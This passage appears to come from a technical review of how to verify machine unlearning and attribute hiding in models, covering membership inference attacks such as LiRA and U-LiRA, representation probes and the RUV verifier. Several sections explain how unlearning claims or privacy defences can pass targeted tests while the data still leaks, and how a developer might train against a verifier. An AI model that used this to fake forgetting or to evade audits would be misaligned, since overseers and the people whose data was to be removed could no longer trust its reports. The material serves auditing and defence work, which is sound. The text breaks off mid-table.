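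Since such a certificate is an upper bound on TV, it stays informative when the developer trains against it. However, it covers only the representation it describes, for the population the verifier sampled. The bound does not apply to a recipient who also sees the original records or an earlier layer of the model.

### The cost in accuracy

An encoder that gives every input the same output hides all information about the input, so it is useless for any task. In the chest X-ray experiments in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, such an encoder reduced the demographic AUROC to 0.502 and the diagnostic AUROC to 0.500. How much a developer can hide while keeping the model accurate depends on how strongly the attribute and the task are related.

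Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B have an illness. If the representation reveals nothing about the group, a classifier must give a positive diagnosis equally often in both. Say it does so for half of each group. It then misses at least 20% of group A's members, who are ill but get a negative result, and wrongly diagnoses at least 20% of group B's. Other common rates shift errors from one group to the other, but the two error rates always sum to at least 40%. In general,

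error in A + error in B ≥ (difference in how common the illness is) − TV.

If a developer claims to have hidden the group completely but reports fewer classifier errors than complete hiding allows, either the claim or the reported error figure must be wrong. The verifier can check for this contradiction without a probe.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a trade-off of the same kind using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Their bound is looser in this example, where it requires the errors to sum to only about 6%. They also prove a minimum error for any adversary,

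H / (2 log₂(6/H)),

where H is the uncertainty in bits about the attribute that remains once the adversary has seen the representation. With nothing revealed and two equally common groups, H is 1 and the guaranteed error is 19%, although the true minimum is 50%.

The larger problem is that nobody knows H. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss of the best adversary their algorithm found. An adversary's loss can never be less than H and may be much more, so this substitution can overstate the guarantee. If training had stopped with an adversary that was performing poorly, as it did for Elazar and Goldberg, the formula would seem to limit how well any other adversary could do, even though only that one had failed. This type of guarantee needs a lower bound on H that doesn't come from the adversary.

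He and colleagues studied the trade-off on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Hiding the tube completely would force the two error rates to sum to at least 77%, by the inequality above.

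LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, but a nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE mainly affected linear classifiers because it stopped only linear classifiers from detecting the tube. An attacker could still detect tubes using a nonlinear probe, with an AUROC of 0.804.

The attack's overall AUROC of 0.804 reflects information beyond the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. When He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis, the attack still scored 0.771. LEACE had disrupted the attacker's comparisons between patients with different diagnoses, which lowered the overall score and hid the leak within each group.

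If the recipient is supposed to learn whether a patient has a collapsed lung, a better target is to equalise the means of patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis. The developer generally cannot equalise the overall means as well. Patients with tubes have more collapsed lungs, so if the means are equal within each diagnosis, they must differ overall unless the representation has lost its linear signal for the task. He and colleagues built a version of LEACE for the within-diagnosis target. It brought the linear classifier's score back up to 0.865 and left the attack's score within each diagnosis almost unchanged, at 0.767. An audit that ignored the diagnosis would have ranked the two methods wrongly, because the overall attack scored 0.857 against the new version and 0.804 against the original.

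## Does a membership inference rate near chance show that data was forgotten?

A membership inference attack scores 50% if it cannot tell forgotten records from an equal number of unseen ones. Developers often present such a score as evidence of forgetting, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attack was and whether the developer trained against it.

### From one threshold to a test for each record

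Training pushes a model's confidence on its training records towards 100%, and the simplest attacks rely on this. The attacker picks a threshold, say 95%, and guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence in the correct label is higher. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data to imitate the target model. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow models were trained on, they can see which threshold works best.

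A single threshold works poorly because some records are much harder than others. A model may be 99% confident about a clear photograph of a truck that it has never seen, and only 88% confident about a mislabelled picture that it has memorised. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, therefore runs a separate test for each record. Hayes and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without it.
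2. For each model, the attacker converts the confidence p in the correct label to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from the rest.
4. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio points to membership.

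Suppose the values for the mislabelled picture average 2 in models trained on it and −3 in models that were not, while the values for the truck average 5.5 and 5, all with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives each picture a value of 2, which is 88% confidence, the ratio is about 270,000 for the mislabelled picture and 0.2 for the truck. A 95% confidence threshold would have classified both as non-members.

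Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning as U-LiRA. The first group of shadow models now trains on the record and then unlearns it, while the second group, as in LiRA, never trains on it. A score of 50% therefore means that the attack could not tell forgotten records from records left out of training. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (July 2026) still described U-LiRA as the strongest attack of this kind for testing unlearning.

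The attack takes a lot of computation. For their image experiments, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 models and ran unlearning 40 times on each, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for a single method. A verifier also needs the developer's training and unlearning procedures to build the shadow models. If the developer disclosed one procedure and used another, the curves would come from the wrong models.

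Few outsiders could mount such an attack, so it may exaggerate the practical risk to privacy from ordinary attackers. This matters less for the claim that the data no longer influence the model, which is false if anyone can detect their influence. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that evaluators usually assume a powerful attacker with extensive knowledge. They have good reason to, because a badly informed attack would fail against many models that had forgotten nothing.

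### How averages hide leakage

Suppose an attack knows the right answer for 1% of records, members and non-members alike, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%.

In a test on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, a rate half a percentage point above chance is within ordinary sampling error, even when the attack has identified 100 members with certainty.

Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The attacker sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags no more than, say, 0.1% of non-members, and the statistic is the share of members that it then flags correctly. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of them. The attack in the example would flag about 1.1%, eleven times as many. (Differential privacy, a formal guarantee, limits how far the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate.)

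Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) object in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that this rate is still an average over members. They imagine a model that reveals only whether one particular person was in its training data. With 50,000 records, exposing that person raises the true positive rate by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, so the model passes even though that person has no privacy.

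Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members across the whole dataset. They then used 20,000 trained models to measure the rate for each image separately, and it was 99.9% for the most exposed image.

### Putting the attack into the training objective

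A developer can make an attack's success rate part of what the model minimises. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, did this for ordinary training, with no unlearning involved. Their objective is

min over classifiers [ prediction error + λ × (max over attacks of the attack's gain) ].

In each round, they updated an attack network for several steps and then updated the classifier once against it. They argued that this trained the classifier against the strongest possible attack, so no attacker could do better and membership privacy was guaranteed. The attack's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6% on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, and from 63% to 51% on Texas100, which contains hospital records. The guarantee holds only if training finds the strongest attack, and an attack network trained in alternation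 with a classifier often hasn't fully adapted to the classifier's latest version.

Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, avoid that lag. They treat unlearning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds. The developer releases an unlearned model, and an auditor fits the best attack to it. Knowing that the auditor will do this, the developer minimises

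L(retained set) + α × M(auditor's attack),

where L is the model's error on the retained set, M is the attack's success at separating forgotten records from test records, and α is the weight on defeating the attack. The auditor uses a linear classifier, which is simple enough to fit fully at every step. A result from calculus, the implicit function theorem, then gives the change in the fitted attack for any small change in the model, so each update takes the auditor's response into account.

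Di and colleagues had an image classifier forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10:

| Model | Attack accuracy | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 50.7% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Stackelberg game | 52.0% | 93.5% | 89.4% |
| Random-label unlearning | 52.2% | 98.1% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 54.1% | 98.5% | 91.1% |
| SCRUB | 55.3% | 99.6% | 92.5% |

The game had the lowest attack accuracy of any approximate method tested. But random-label unlearning came within 0.2 percentage points of it while still classifying 98.1% of the forgotten images correctly, almost six points more than the retrained model. An attacker could have used a simpler rule and guessed "forgotten" whenever the model classified an image correctly. That rule's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the model's accuracy on forgotten images and on test images. It is 53.0% for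 random-label unlearning, slightly better than the fitted attack, 52.1% for the game, and 49.7% for the retrained model. So the game's model was still a little more accurate on forgotten images than on new ones, and it lost 3.5 points of test accuracy.

A membership inference attack doesn't always score 50% on a model that never saw the data. When Di and colleagues had models forget a whole class, the attack scored 99% even against the model retrained without that class, because images from the missing class look nothing like the other test images. If the attack scored near chance on an unlearned model, that model would be behaving differently from the retrained one.

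Di and colleagues argue that a failed membership inference attack is better evidence of forgetting than low accuracy on the forget set. Accuracy can mislead because some records are easy or hard whether or not a model has trained on them. Membership inference attacks had also detected traces of training data in earlier research. Di and colleagues conclude that if even a sophisticated attack cannot distinguish forgotten records from unseen ones, it is reasonable to expect that the forgotten records no longer influence the model.

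The argument is sound if the attack is close to the best one possible. Their attack was refitted, which is a strength, and its failure is good evidence that other linear attacks on the same outputs would also fail. But it applied one rule to every record, so it could not exploit the differences between records that LiRA uses. They also evaluated the finished models with the same type of attack that the training had targeted. Later work on adversarial regularization shows how much this can matter.

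### Retesting with attacks that training did not include

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) retested that defence with simple threshold attacks, allowing a different threshold for each class. They recommended adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and also applies it to the shadow models. They also retested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the confidences a trained model outputs.

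| Defence and dataset | Attack accuracy reported with the defence | Song and Mittal's best attack | Their best attack without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization, Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Adversarial regularization, Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| MemGuard, Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% | 78.1% |
| MemGuard, Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% | 79.4% |

On Purchase100, adversarial regularization removed 91% of the advantage over guessing for the attack it targeted, but only 44% for Song and Mittal's best attack. Testing with the targeted attack therefore made the defence look about twice as effective as it was.

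A simple check would have revealed the problem without a new attack. The defended Purchase100 model classified 92.7% of its training records and 76.6% of test records correctly, so an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model was right would have scored 58%. The reported attack accuracy of 51.6% was therefore too low to be believable. A verifier can run the same check on any model in a few minutes.

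Song and Mittal also compared the defence with early stopping, which means ending ordinary training sooner. When they stopped training at about the same test accuracy as the defended models, their best attack scored 59.2% on Purchase100 and 59.5% on Texas100. The attack term in the objective had provided almost no more protection than shorter training would have.

MemGuard fails because it never changes the predicted label. It only adjusts the reported confidences until a membership classifier outputs exactly 0.5. The Texas100 model classified nearly all its training records correctly, but only 52% of test records. A rule that labels a record as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly therefore had 74.2% accuracy both with and without MemGuard.

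Label-only attacks, which ignore confidences and use only the predicted labels, are a useful check on any defence of this type. Aerni and colleagues tried one on HAMP, a defence that replaces a model's confidences with random ones in the same order. Standard LiRA found only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the label-only attack found almost three times as many. It recorded whether the model correctly classified each of 18 slightly altered copies of an image, since a model tends to stay right on altered copies of images it has memorised.

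If a confidence-based attack fails but a label-only attack succeeds, the defence has hidden the leak without removing it. If both fail, that is weaker evidence that the leak is gone, because labels carry little information and even a strong confidence-based attack such as LiRA can fail when the provider controls the outputs.

### Per-record attacks on unlearned models

Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with a population attack, which applies the same rule to every record. They used the strongest population attack they had implemented and fitted it directly to the outputs of the model under test, an advantage U-LiRA did not have. Each image classifier had to forget 200 images from one class.

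Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. Two unlearning methods reduced the population attack's accuracy to below 55%. SCRUB pushes the model's answers on images it is meant to forget away from the original ones, while holding its other answers in place. The second method fine-tunes the model while driving many of its weights towards zero. Against both methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's.

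They also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, then tried to make it forget some of the invented ones. For invented personal details and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%, however long the unlearning ran. The population attack was much less accurate, so a verifier who relied on it could have concluded that the model had forgotten these examples.

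For random strings of characters, however, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning, then rose again, reaching its original level by the tenth. By then the model gave the forgotten strings a much lower probability than strings it had never seen. A retrained model would give both about the same probability, so U-LiRA could identify the forgotten strings by their unusually low probability.

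An attack that looks only for unusually high confidence would have missed this, and might have made it look like exceptional success. If such an attack is right 20% of the time, an attacker who reverses every guess is right 80% of the time, even though 20% looks better than chance to the developer. As with the Information Difference Index, a verifier should also reject scores well below the retrained reference.

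Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this overshoot with an unlearning method that took U-LiRA into account. It stopped unlearning each string once the string's probability had fallen to the average for models not trained on it. U-LiRA still scored over 75%, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of the strings it had already finished. This simple first attempt on one small dataset shows that passing U-LiRA is hard, but not whether a more determined developer could do it.

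Such a developer could also exploit a known weakness in U-LiRA, which summarises the outputs for each record with a normal curve and so captures only their mean and variance. In an artificial example, Hayes and colleagues gave the forgotten record's values two separate peaks but almost the same mean and variance as the unseen ones. U-LiRA scored about 58%, while a version that fitted more flexible curves scored nearly 80%. For one real image, the scores were 50.1% and 55.6%. A verifier can avoid this weakness by using the flexible version, though it needs more shadow models to fit the curves well.

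Checking only the forget set can miss harm to people whose data was retained. After unlearning with SCRUB or the sparse method, U-LiRA's confidence about membership rose for over half of the retained images. Many methods fine-tune on the retained set, which may make the model memorise that data more strongly.

Training shadow models takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for attacks that need less. Hayes and colleagues found that the population attack and U-LiRA ranked unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this finding to justify using less compute-intensive attacks when it compares methods with and without its own additions. That seems reasonable as long as nobody has tuned the methods against those attacks. The Purchase100 results show that such tuning can quickly make an attack's score diverge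 from the real leakage.

Another shortcut is to run U-LiRA with very few shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) used three per group to test whether twelve methods made a model forget a whole class, and the attack still scored between 68% and 98%. Scores that high are evidence that all twelve methods failed, but a score near 50% would have been much weaker evidence of forgetting, because three values are too few to estimate a distribution.

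### Which records to attack

Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 models to measure the risk to every record separately. They propose a test that needs fewer models and uses canaries, which are records planted in the training data to stand in for the most vulnerable real ones. With 500 mislabelled images as canaries, they closely reproduced the result for the most exposed image using 64 models. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images instead gave a true positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

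They retested five defences this way, all tuned to at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adapted the canaries to each defence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate was between two and more than fifty times as high as for ordinary images. Three of the defences show why the choice of canary matters:

- Data-free distillation trains the released model only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the most private defences on ordinary images, but the attack found 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries, the second-worst result of the five.
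- SELENA trains several models on different parts of the data, and then teaches the released model about each image using only models that never saw it. Its designers had proved that this leaks nothing to an attacker who queries only the image in question. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% when a second copy of each image could also be in the data, because the wrong label reached the released model through the copy.
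- Self-supervised learning does most of its training without labels, so mislabelled images were no easier to find than ordinary ones. When the canaries were images of unfamiliar kinds, an attack on the model's internal representations found up to 65%.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues trained models with added noise, using settings too weak to give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee. Other defences with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much as these models, so accuracy alone does not explain the leakage.

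In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to forget sets. They had each model forget a mix of images that were easy and hard for LiRA to identify in ordinary models. Their own attack, RULI, uses flexible curves. It also compares each forgotten record with the same record in models that were not trained on it but had unlearned something else, so that side effects of unlearning appear on both sides of the comparison. The table gives the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would also score 1%.

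| Attack and records | SCRUB | Sparse method |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, random images from one class | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| RULI, random images from one class | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| U-LiRA, vulnerable images | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| RULI, vulnerable images | 11.8% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, most of the increase came from the choice of images, and less from the better attack. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that unlearning methods average their updates over batches, so a batch of mostly ordinary records does not change the model enough to remove the strongly memorised ones. In a test of unlearning memorised seven-word sequences from a language model, RULI's true positive rate reached 54% at the same false positive rate.

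The membership inference rate for the sparse method stayed close to chance throughout, but this did not show that the data was forgotten. In a second test, an attacker tried to distinguish the unlearned model's output on a forgotten image from a retrained model's output on an image it was not trained on. The attacker was right 81.1% of the time, so the sparse method had not produced a model that behaves like a retrained one.

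The 81.1% does not prove that the forgotten images still influenced the model, because much of it could come from damage the method did to the whole model. Accuracy on the vulnerable images that the model was supposed to keep was 45.1%, compared with 96.2% for retraining. A near-chance score on the first test supports a claim that outsiders cannot tell who asked for deletion, but a claim that unlearning is equivalent to retraining has to be checked with the second.

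### Attacks that disagree

Two attacks with similar overall scores can still identify different people. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks on ordinary models, with each run's false positive rate set to 10%. It measured the overlap between two runs as the number of members both found, divided by the number at least one found. Repeating an attack on the same model with a different random seed gave an average overlap below 0.4 for every attack except a simple loss threshold, which involves no randomness. Even when six runs of each attack were pooled, the overlap between most pairs of attacks was below 0.4.

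Much of the disagreement came from how each run divided and shuffled the data for its shadow models. Using more shadow models reduced the disagreement only slightly. A verifier who runs LiRA once and finds no trace of a particular customer's record therefore cannot tell that customer much, because another run might well have found one.

Running several attacks helps find more members, but their false positives add up, so a fair comparison with a single attack has to hold the overall false positive rate fixed. Wang and colleagues made that comparison on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their combined attack found five times as many members as the best single attack.

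## Do measurements inside the model, or attempts to restore what was removed, hold up better?

A developer can change a model's outputs without changing most of its internal computation. Membership inference attacks mostly use outputs, so some verifiers now examine the model's representations instead, or retrain it briefly to see whether the forgotten material comes back. Both kinds of test catch violations that output tests miss. A few developers have trained against internal scores, and in most cases a different test still found some of what the training was meant to remove.

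### Classes that a probe can still find

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget whole classes. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe on its representations of every class, including the forgotten ones. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Model | Outputs, CIFAR-10 (1 class) | Probe, CIFAR-10 (1 class) | Probe, CIFAR-100 (1 class) | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet (20 classes) |
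|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| Random-label unlearning | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

SalUn is a version of random-label unlearning that changes only the weights with the most effect on the forgotten images. NegGrad+ raises the model's error on those images. UNSIR uses artificial noise to damage the model's performance on the forgotten class, then repairs its performance on the other classes.

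All five methods succeeded on CIFAR-10 when judged by outputs. The probe recovered the class almost as well after SalUn as before it. But it also scored 77.4% on a model retrained without the class, because features learned from other images help a probe recognise new kinds of object once it has labelled examples. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence of a violation only if it exceeds the retrained model's. SalUn and random-label unlearning failed by that standard, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ did not.

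The retrained model used as the reference can have erratic scores. When the task was to forget one CIFAR-100 class, which has only 100 test images, the retrained model scored higher than the original, so every method would have passed. When Gao and colleagues removed ten classes, the retrained model's score fell to 60.9%, and every method scored above it.

Gao and colleagues trace the mismatch to the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the representations of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards that mean. After unlearning, the weights for the forgotten class point elsewhere, but the representations of its images still cluster together. To test this explanation, they applied seven unlearning methods to the last layer alone. With every method, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0.01% or less, while accuracy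 on the other classes stayed at 93% to 95%. Because only the last layer changed, the representations were identical to the original model's.

A verifier can also probe with very few examples. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, averaged the representations of five forgotten images into a prototype, then checked whether other images of the class lay closer to it than to the prototypes of other classes. On CIFAR-10 this recovered 93.2% of them after SalUn, 41.5% in a retrained model and 25.5% in an untrained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 25.5%, 25.5% and 22.4%. The test therefore separates SalUn from retraining on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and a verifier who had only the CIFAR-100 score would not know about this difference.

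Prototype recovery can also change without any erasure. When Habbati and colleagues forced the unlearning updates into the earlier layers, the outputs still showed forgetting and a linear probe could still separate the class. The choice of layers affected only prototype recovery.

### Ten retrained models as a yardstick

Retraining is random, so a single retrained model is an unreliable reference. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten such models on CIFAR-10 and measured how much they differed. Their main statistic, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is a rescaled form of HSIC that compares how two networks arrange the same images, with a score of 1 for identical arrangements.

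On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while the original model averaged 0.58 against the retrained ones. After SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forgotten data, the average was 0.60. By this measure, SSD made the model hardly more similar to the retrained ones, although the model's accuracy on the class was zero.

Yong and colleagues used six such statistics. They resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times and measured how often a submission fell outside the retrained range. They flagged the submission if this happened in at least 95% of resamples and cleared it if it happened in 5% or fewer. An eleventh retrained model was cleared on five statistics and inconclusive on the sixth. They also tested seven unlearning methods, including two versions of POUR, which edits representations directly. They flagged six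 of the methods on all six statistics, and the other on four, with inconclusive results on the remaining two.

This test is strict, and its false alarm rate is uncertain because only one honest model was tested. It also detects any departure from retraining, including damage to the model. Amnesiac unlearning had a CKA of 0.09 on the forgotten class, far below the original model's. That looks more like scrambled representations than preserved ones. A verifier with the resources for ten retrained models could also ask the developer to release one of them instead.

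### Facts in language models

A language model can fail to state a fact that its earlier layers still represent. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts with generative probes. They attached a separate copy of the model's final layer to each layer, trained each copy to produce the answers to 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested it on the other 20%.

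The tests covered TOFU's invented authors, MUSE's news articles, and WMDP's questions on hazardous biology. On all three benchmarks, the probes recovered material that the outputs no longer showed. For instance, one MUSE question asks in which year a television presenter hosted a stag party. Models unlearned with two standard methods, NPO and SimNPO, answered 2004 and 2000. Probes on layer 28 of the same models gave the right answer, 2005.

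Changing the type of probe could reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, RMU scored 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while SimNPO scored 41.6% and NPO 42.5%. RMU moves the model's hidden activations for the material to be forgotten away from their original values, and earlier linear probes had found little of that material left. Goel and colleagues' simple probes had also ranked RMU best of five methods on TOFU. But generative probes extracted considerably more from RMU-trained models than the multiple-choice scores or the linear probes suggested.

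Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain mathematically how the outputs can hide a fact. Suppose the hidden state moves in a certain direction depending on the fact. If movement in that direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the token probabilities do not change. More generally, they prove that

I(fact; output | context) ≤ ε² × Var(μ),

where μ is the average position along that direction for each fact, and ε is the most that a unit step can change any token's score, apart from a shift common to all of them. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing. But if the position is +2 for one fact and −2 for another, with random variation of standard deviation 1, a probe that reads it is right about 98% of the time.

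Reisizadeh and colleagues did not probe a model that had never seen the forget set, so nobody can tell how much the probes found in the model and how much they learned from their own training data. The image studies avoided this weakness. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model used on TOFU, each probe has about 260 million weights, which gives it room to learn answers itself. The 400 questions concern only 20 authors, so unless the train-test split kept authors apart, a probe tested on one author's birthplace had already trained on other answers about that author. The layers where probes scored far above the model's own output are still suspicious, but a verifier should run the same probe on a model retrained without the forget set before rejecting a developer's claim of removal.

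### A verifier that looks for change in the right place

A retrained model is usually too expensive, so Zhou and colleagues compare the submitted model with the original one. They first found that submissions that conformed only in their outputs passed checks of accuracy, LiRA and posterior differences (changes in the predicted class probabilities) about 97% of the time. Their alternative, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), works as follows:

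1. The verifier runs the forgotten records, and an equal number of retained ones, through both models and collects the representations. For a forgotten class it uses the layer just before the classifier. For individual records it uses the earlier blocks, and takes retained records from the same classes.
2. For each record it computes four measures of change. They are the turnover among the most active units, the angle between the old and new representations, the share of nearest neighbours that changed, and any fall in the record's similarity to reference records of its class, ranked against what is normal in each model.
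3. For each measure, it subtracts the average for retained records from the average for forgotten ones. Any drift that affects the whole model cancels out.
4. It shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and recomputes the four gaps. This shows how large each gap can get by chance, and the verifier expresses the real gaps in those units.
5. It takes the second-largest of the four and accepts the claim if this exceeds nearly all the second-largest values from the shuffles.

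With a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, a model with gaps of 6, 3.5, 1 and 0.5 passes because its second-largest gap, 3.5, is above the cut-off. A model with gaps of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 fails because its second-largest gap is only 1, so a single odd measurement is not enough to pass a model. Requiring all four gaps to be large would be too strict, since unlearning methods change representations in different ways. In a comparison on the same data, the second-largest rule was right 99.1% of the time for class requests, against 94.5% for the largest gap and 91.9% for the smallest.

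The default assumption in RUV is that no unlearning happened until the evidence shows otherwise. A small forget set therefore makes RUV harder to pass, but it makes a good forget quality score on TOFU easier to get.

Across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, RUV accepted 98.9% of models that had carried out a request to forget a class and 94.9% of those that had carried out a request to forget individual records. It rejected at least 99.5% of the output-only submissions, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 200 or more against them. TruVRF, an older verifier that measures how much training on the forgotten data would still change the weights, rejected only 15.7% of the output-only submissions for class requests and 79.6% for individual records, probably because its measurement depends partly on the model's outputs.

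Zhou and colleagues also submitted models that had done something other than the full request:

| What the developer did | RUV accepts, class request | RUV accepts, individual records |
|---|---|---|
| Removed all the requested data | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Removed three quarters of it | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| Removed one quarter of it | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Removed none of it | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Kept training on all the data | 1.1% | 5.3% |
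| Unlearned the wrong records | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Trained further on the records to be forgotten | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The last three rows are good evidence that RUV responds to more than general change. Without the retained records for comparison, its overall accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for class requests. But RUV is poor at detecting incomplete removal. Against a developer who removed three quarters of a class, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

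A more serious limit is that RUV shows the developer changed how the model represents the requested data in particular, but doesn't measure whether the change removed the data's influence. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, RUV accepted SalUn 99.0% of the time and SCRUB 99.2%, and Zhou and colleagues scored these as correct decisions. Yet on the same dataset and type of network, probes recovered the forgotten class much better after SalUn than after retraining, though the studies may have used different unlearning settings. If those SalUn models count as violators, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1.01.

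The gap also matters if a developer trains against RUV, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. They prove that a submitted model with no change specific to the forgotten records passes no more often than the chosen false positive rate. They then argue that faking such a change would take at least as much work as unlearning, because a developer would first need a properly unlearned model to imitate. But SalUn and SCRUB pass without such a model, so the argument doesn't cover every way to pass. RUV also assumes that the verifier receives the submitted model's real activations.

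### Internal scores as training targets

Gao and colleagues tried to repair the mismatch they had found. During unlearning, they set the last layer's weights for each class equal to the mean representation of that class's images. The model could then no longer lower its output accuracy on a class by changing only the last layer, so any drop had to come from the representations. In effect, the training targeted a simple internal test that assigns each image to the nearest class mean. The table gives accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

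| Model | Outputs | Nearest class mean | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 47.1% | 77.4% |
| SalUn | 0% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| SalUn, tied to class means | 78.1% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| SCRUB, tied to class means | 33.8% | 35.5% | 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 62.7% | 85.3% |
| UNSIR, tied to class means | 12.9% | 9.3% | 31.2% |

With UNSIR, the targeted score fell to 9.3%, about chance for ten classes. The refitted probe's score also fell, by 54 percentage points, so the training did remove information. But the probe still scored 31.2%, which a verifier who relied on class means would have missed. The other methods improved much less, and SalUn no longer produced forgetting in the model's outputs.

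Gao and colleagues treat lower scores as better and present it as an achievement that tied models can score below the retrained reference. That suits a developer who wants the model to be bad at recognising the class. But if the developer claims that the data no longer influence the model, a score well below the reference is a failure, as it is on the Information Difference Index.

In *DECAF*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to break up the cluster that a forgotten class forms in the representations. Their method trains only on the forgotten images, with added noise. It lowers the model's confidence in the right label and spreads its predictions over many classes. To test the result, they sorted the representations into nine groups and then into ten, and used three standard scores to compare how distinct the groups were. If adding the tenth group made all three scores worse, they judged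 that the class no longer formed its own cluster and called the model safe.

DECAF passed by a very small margin, and the retrained model also passed. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, fell by 0.002 for DECAF and rose by 0.001 for ordinary fine-tuning, which therefore failed. On the other two scores, the tenth group worsened the clustering slightly more for fine-tuning than for DECAF. A third method, FCS, also passed, although a membership inference attack on it was right 69.3% of the time, the highest rate in the study.

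DECAF did less well on the other tests than on the cluster test. The attack scored 58.4% on DECAF and 51.7% on the retrained model. On an index of relearning time, DECAF scored 0.38, far below the retrained model's 1 but above the other approximate methods, which scored between 0.02 and 0.10. DECAF had therefore improved on something that its training did not target directly. Le and colleagues did not report a linear probe, which they consider resource-intensive because it needs labels and further training. A verifier would most want to see that result, because the original model's problem was that a probe could read the class.

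Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains generative probes at four layers to reproduce the forgotten text, then changes the model to raise the probes' error. PARS adds this to NPO, which targets only the model's outputs, so comparing the two shows the effect of also targeting the probes. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Test | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, correct answers | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
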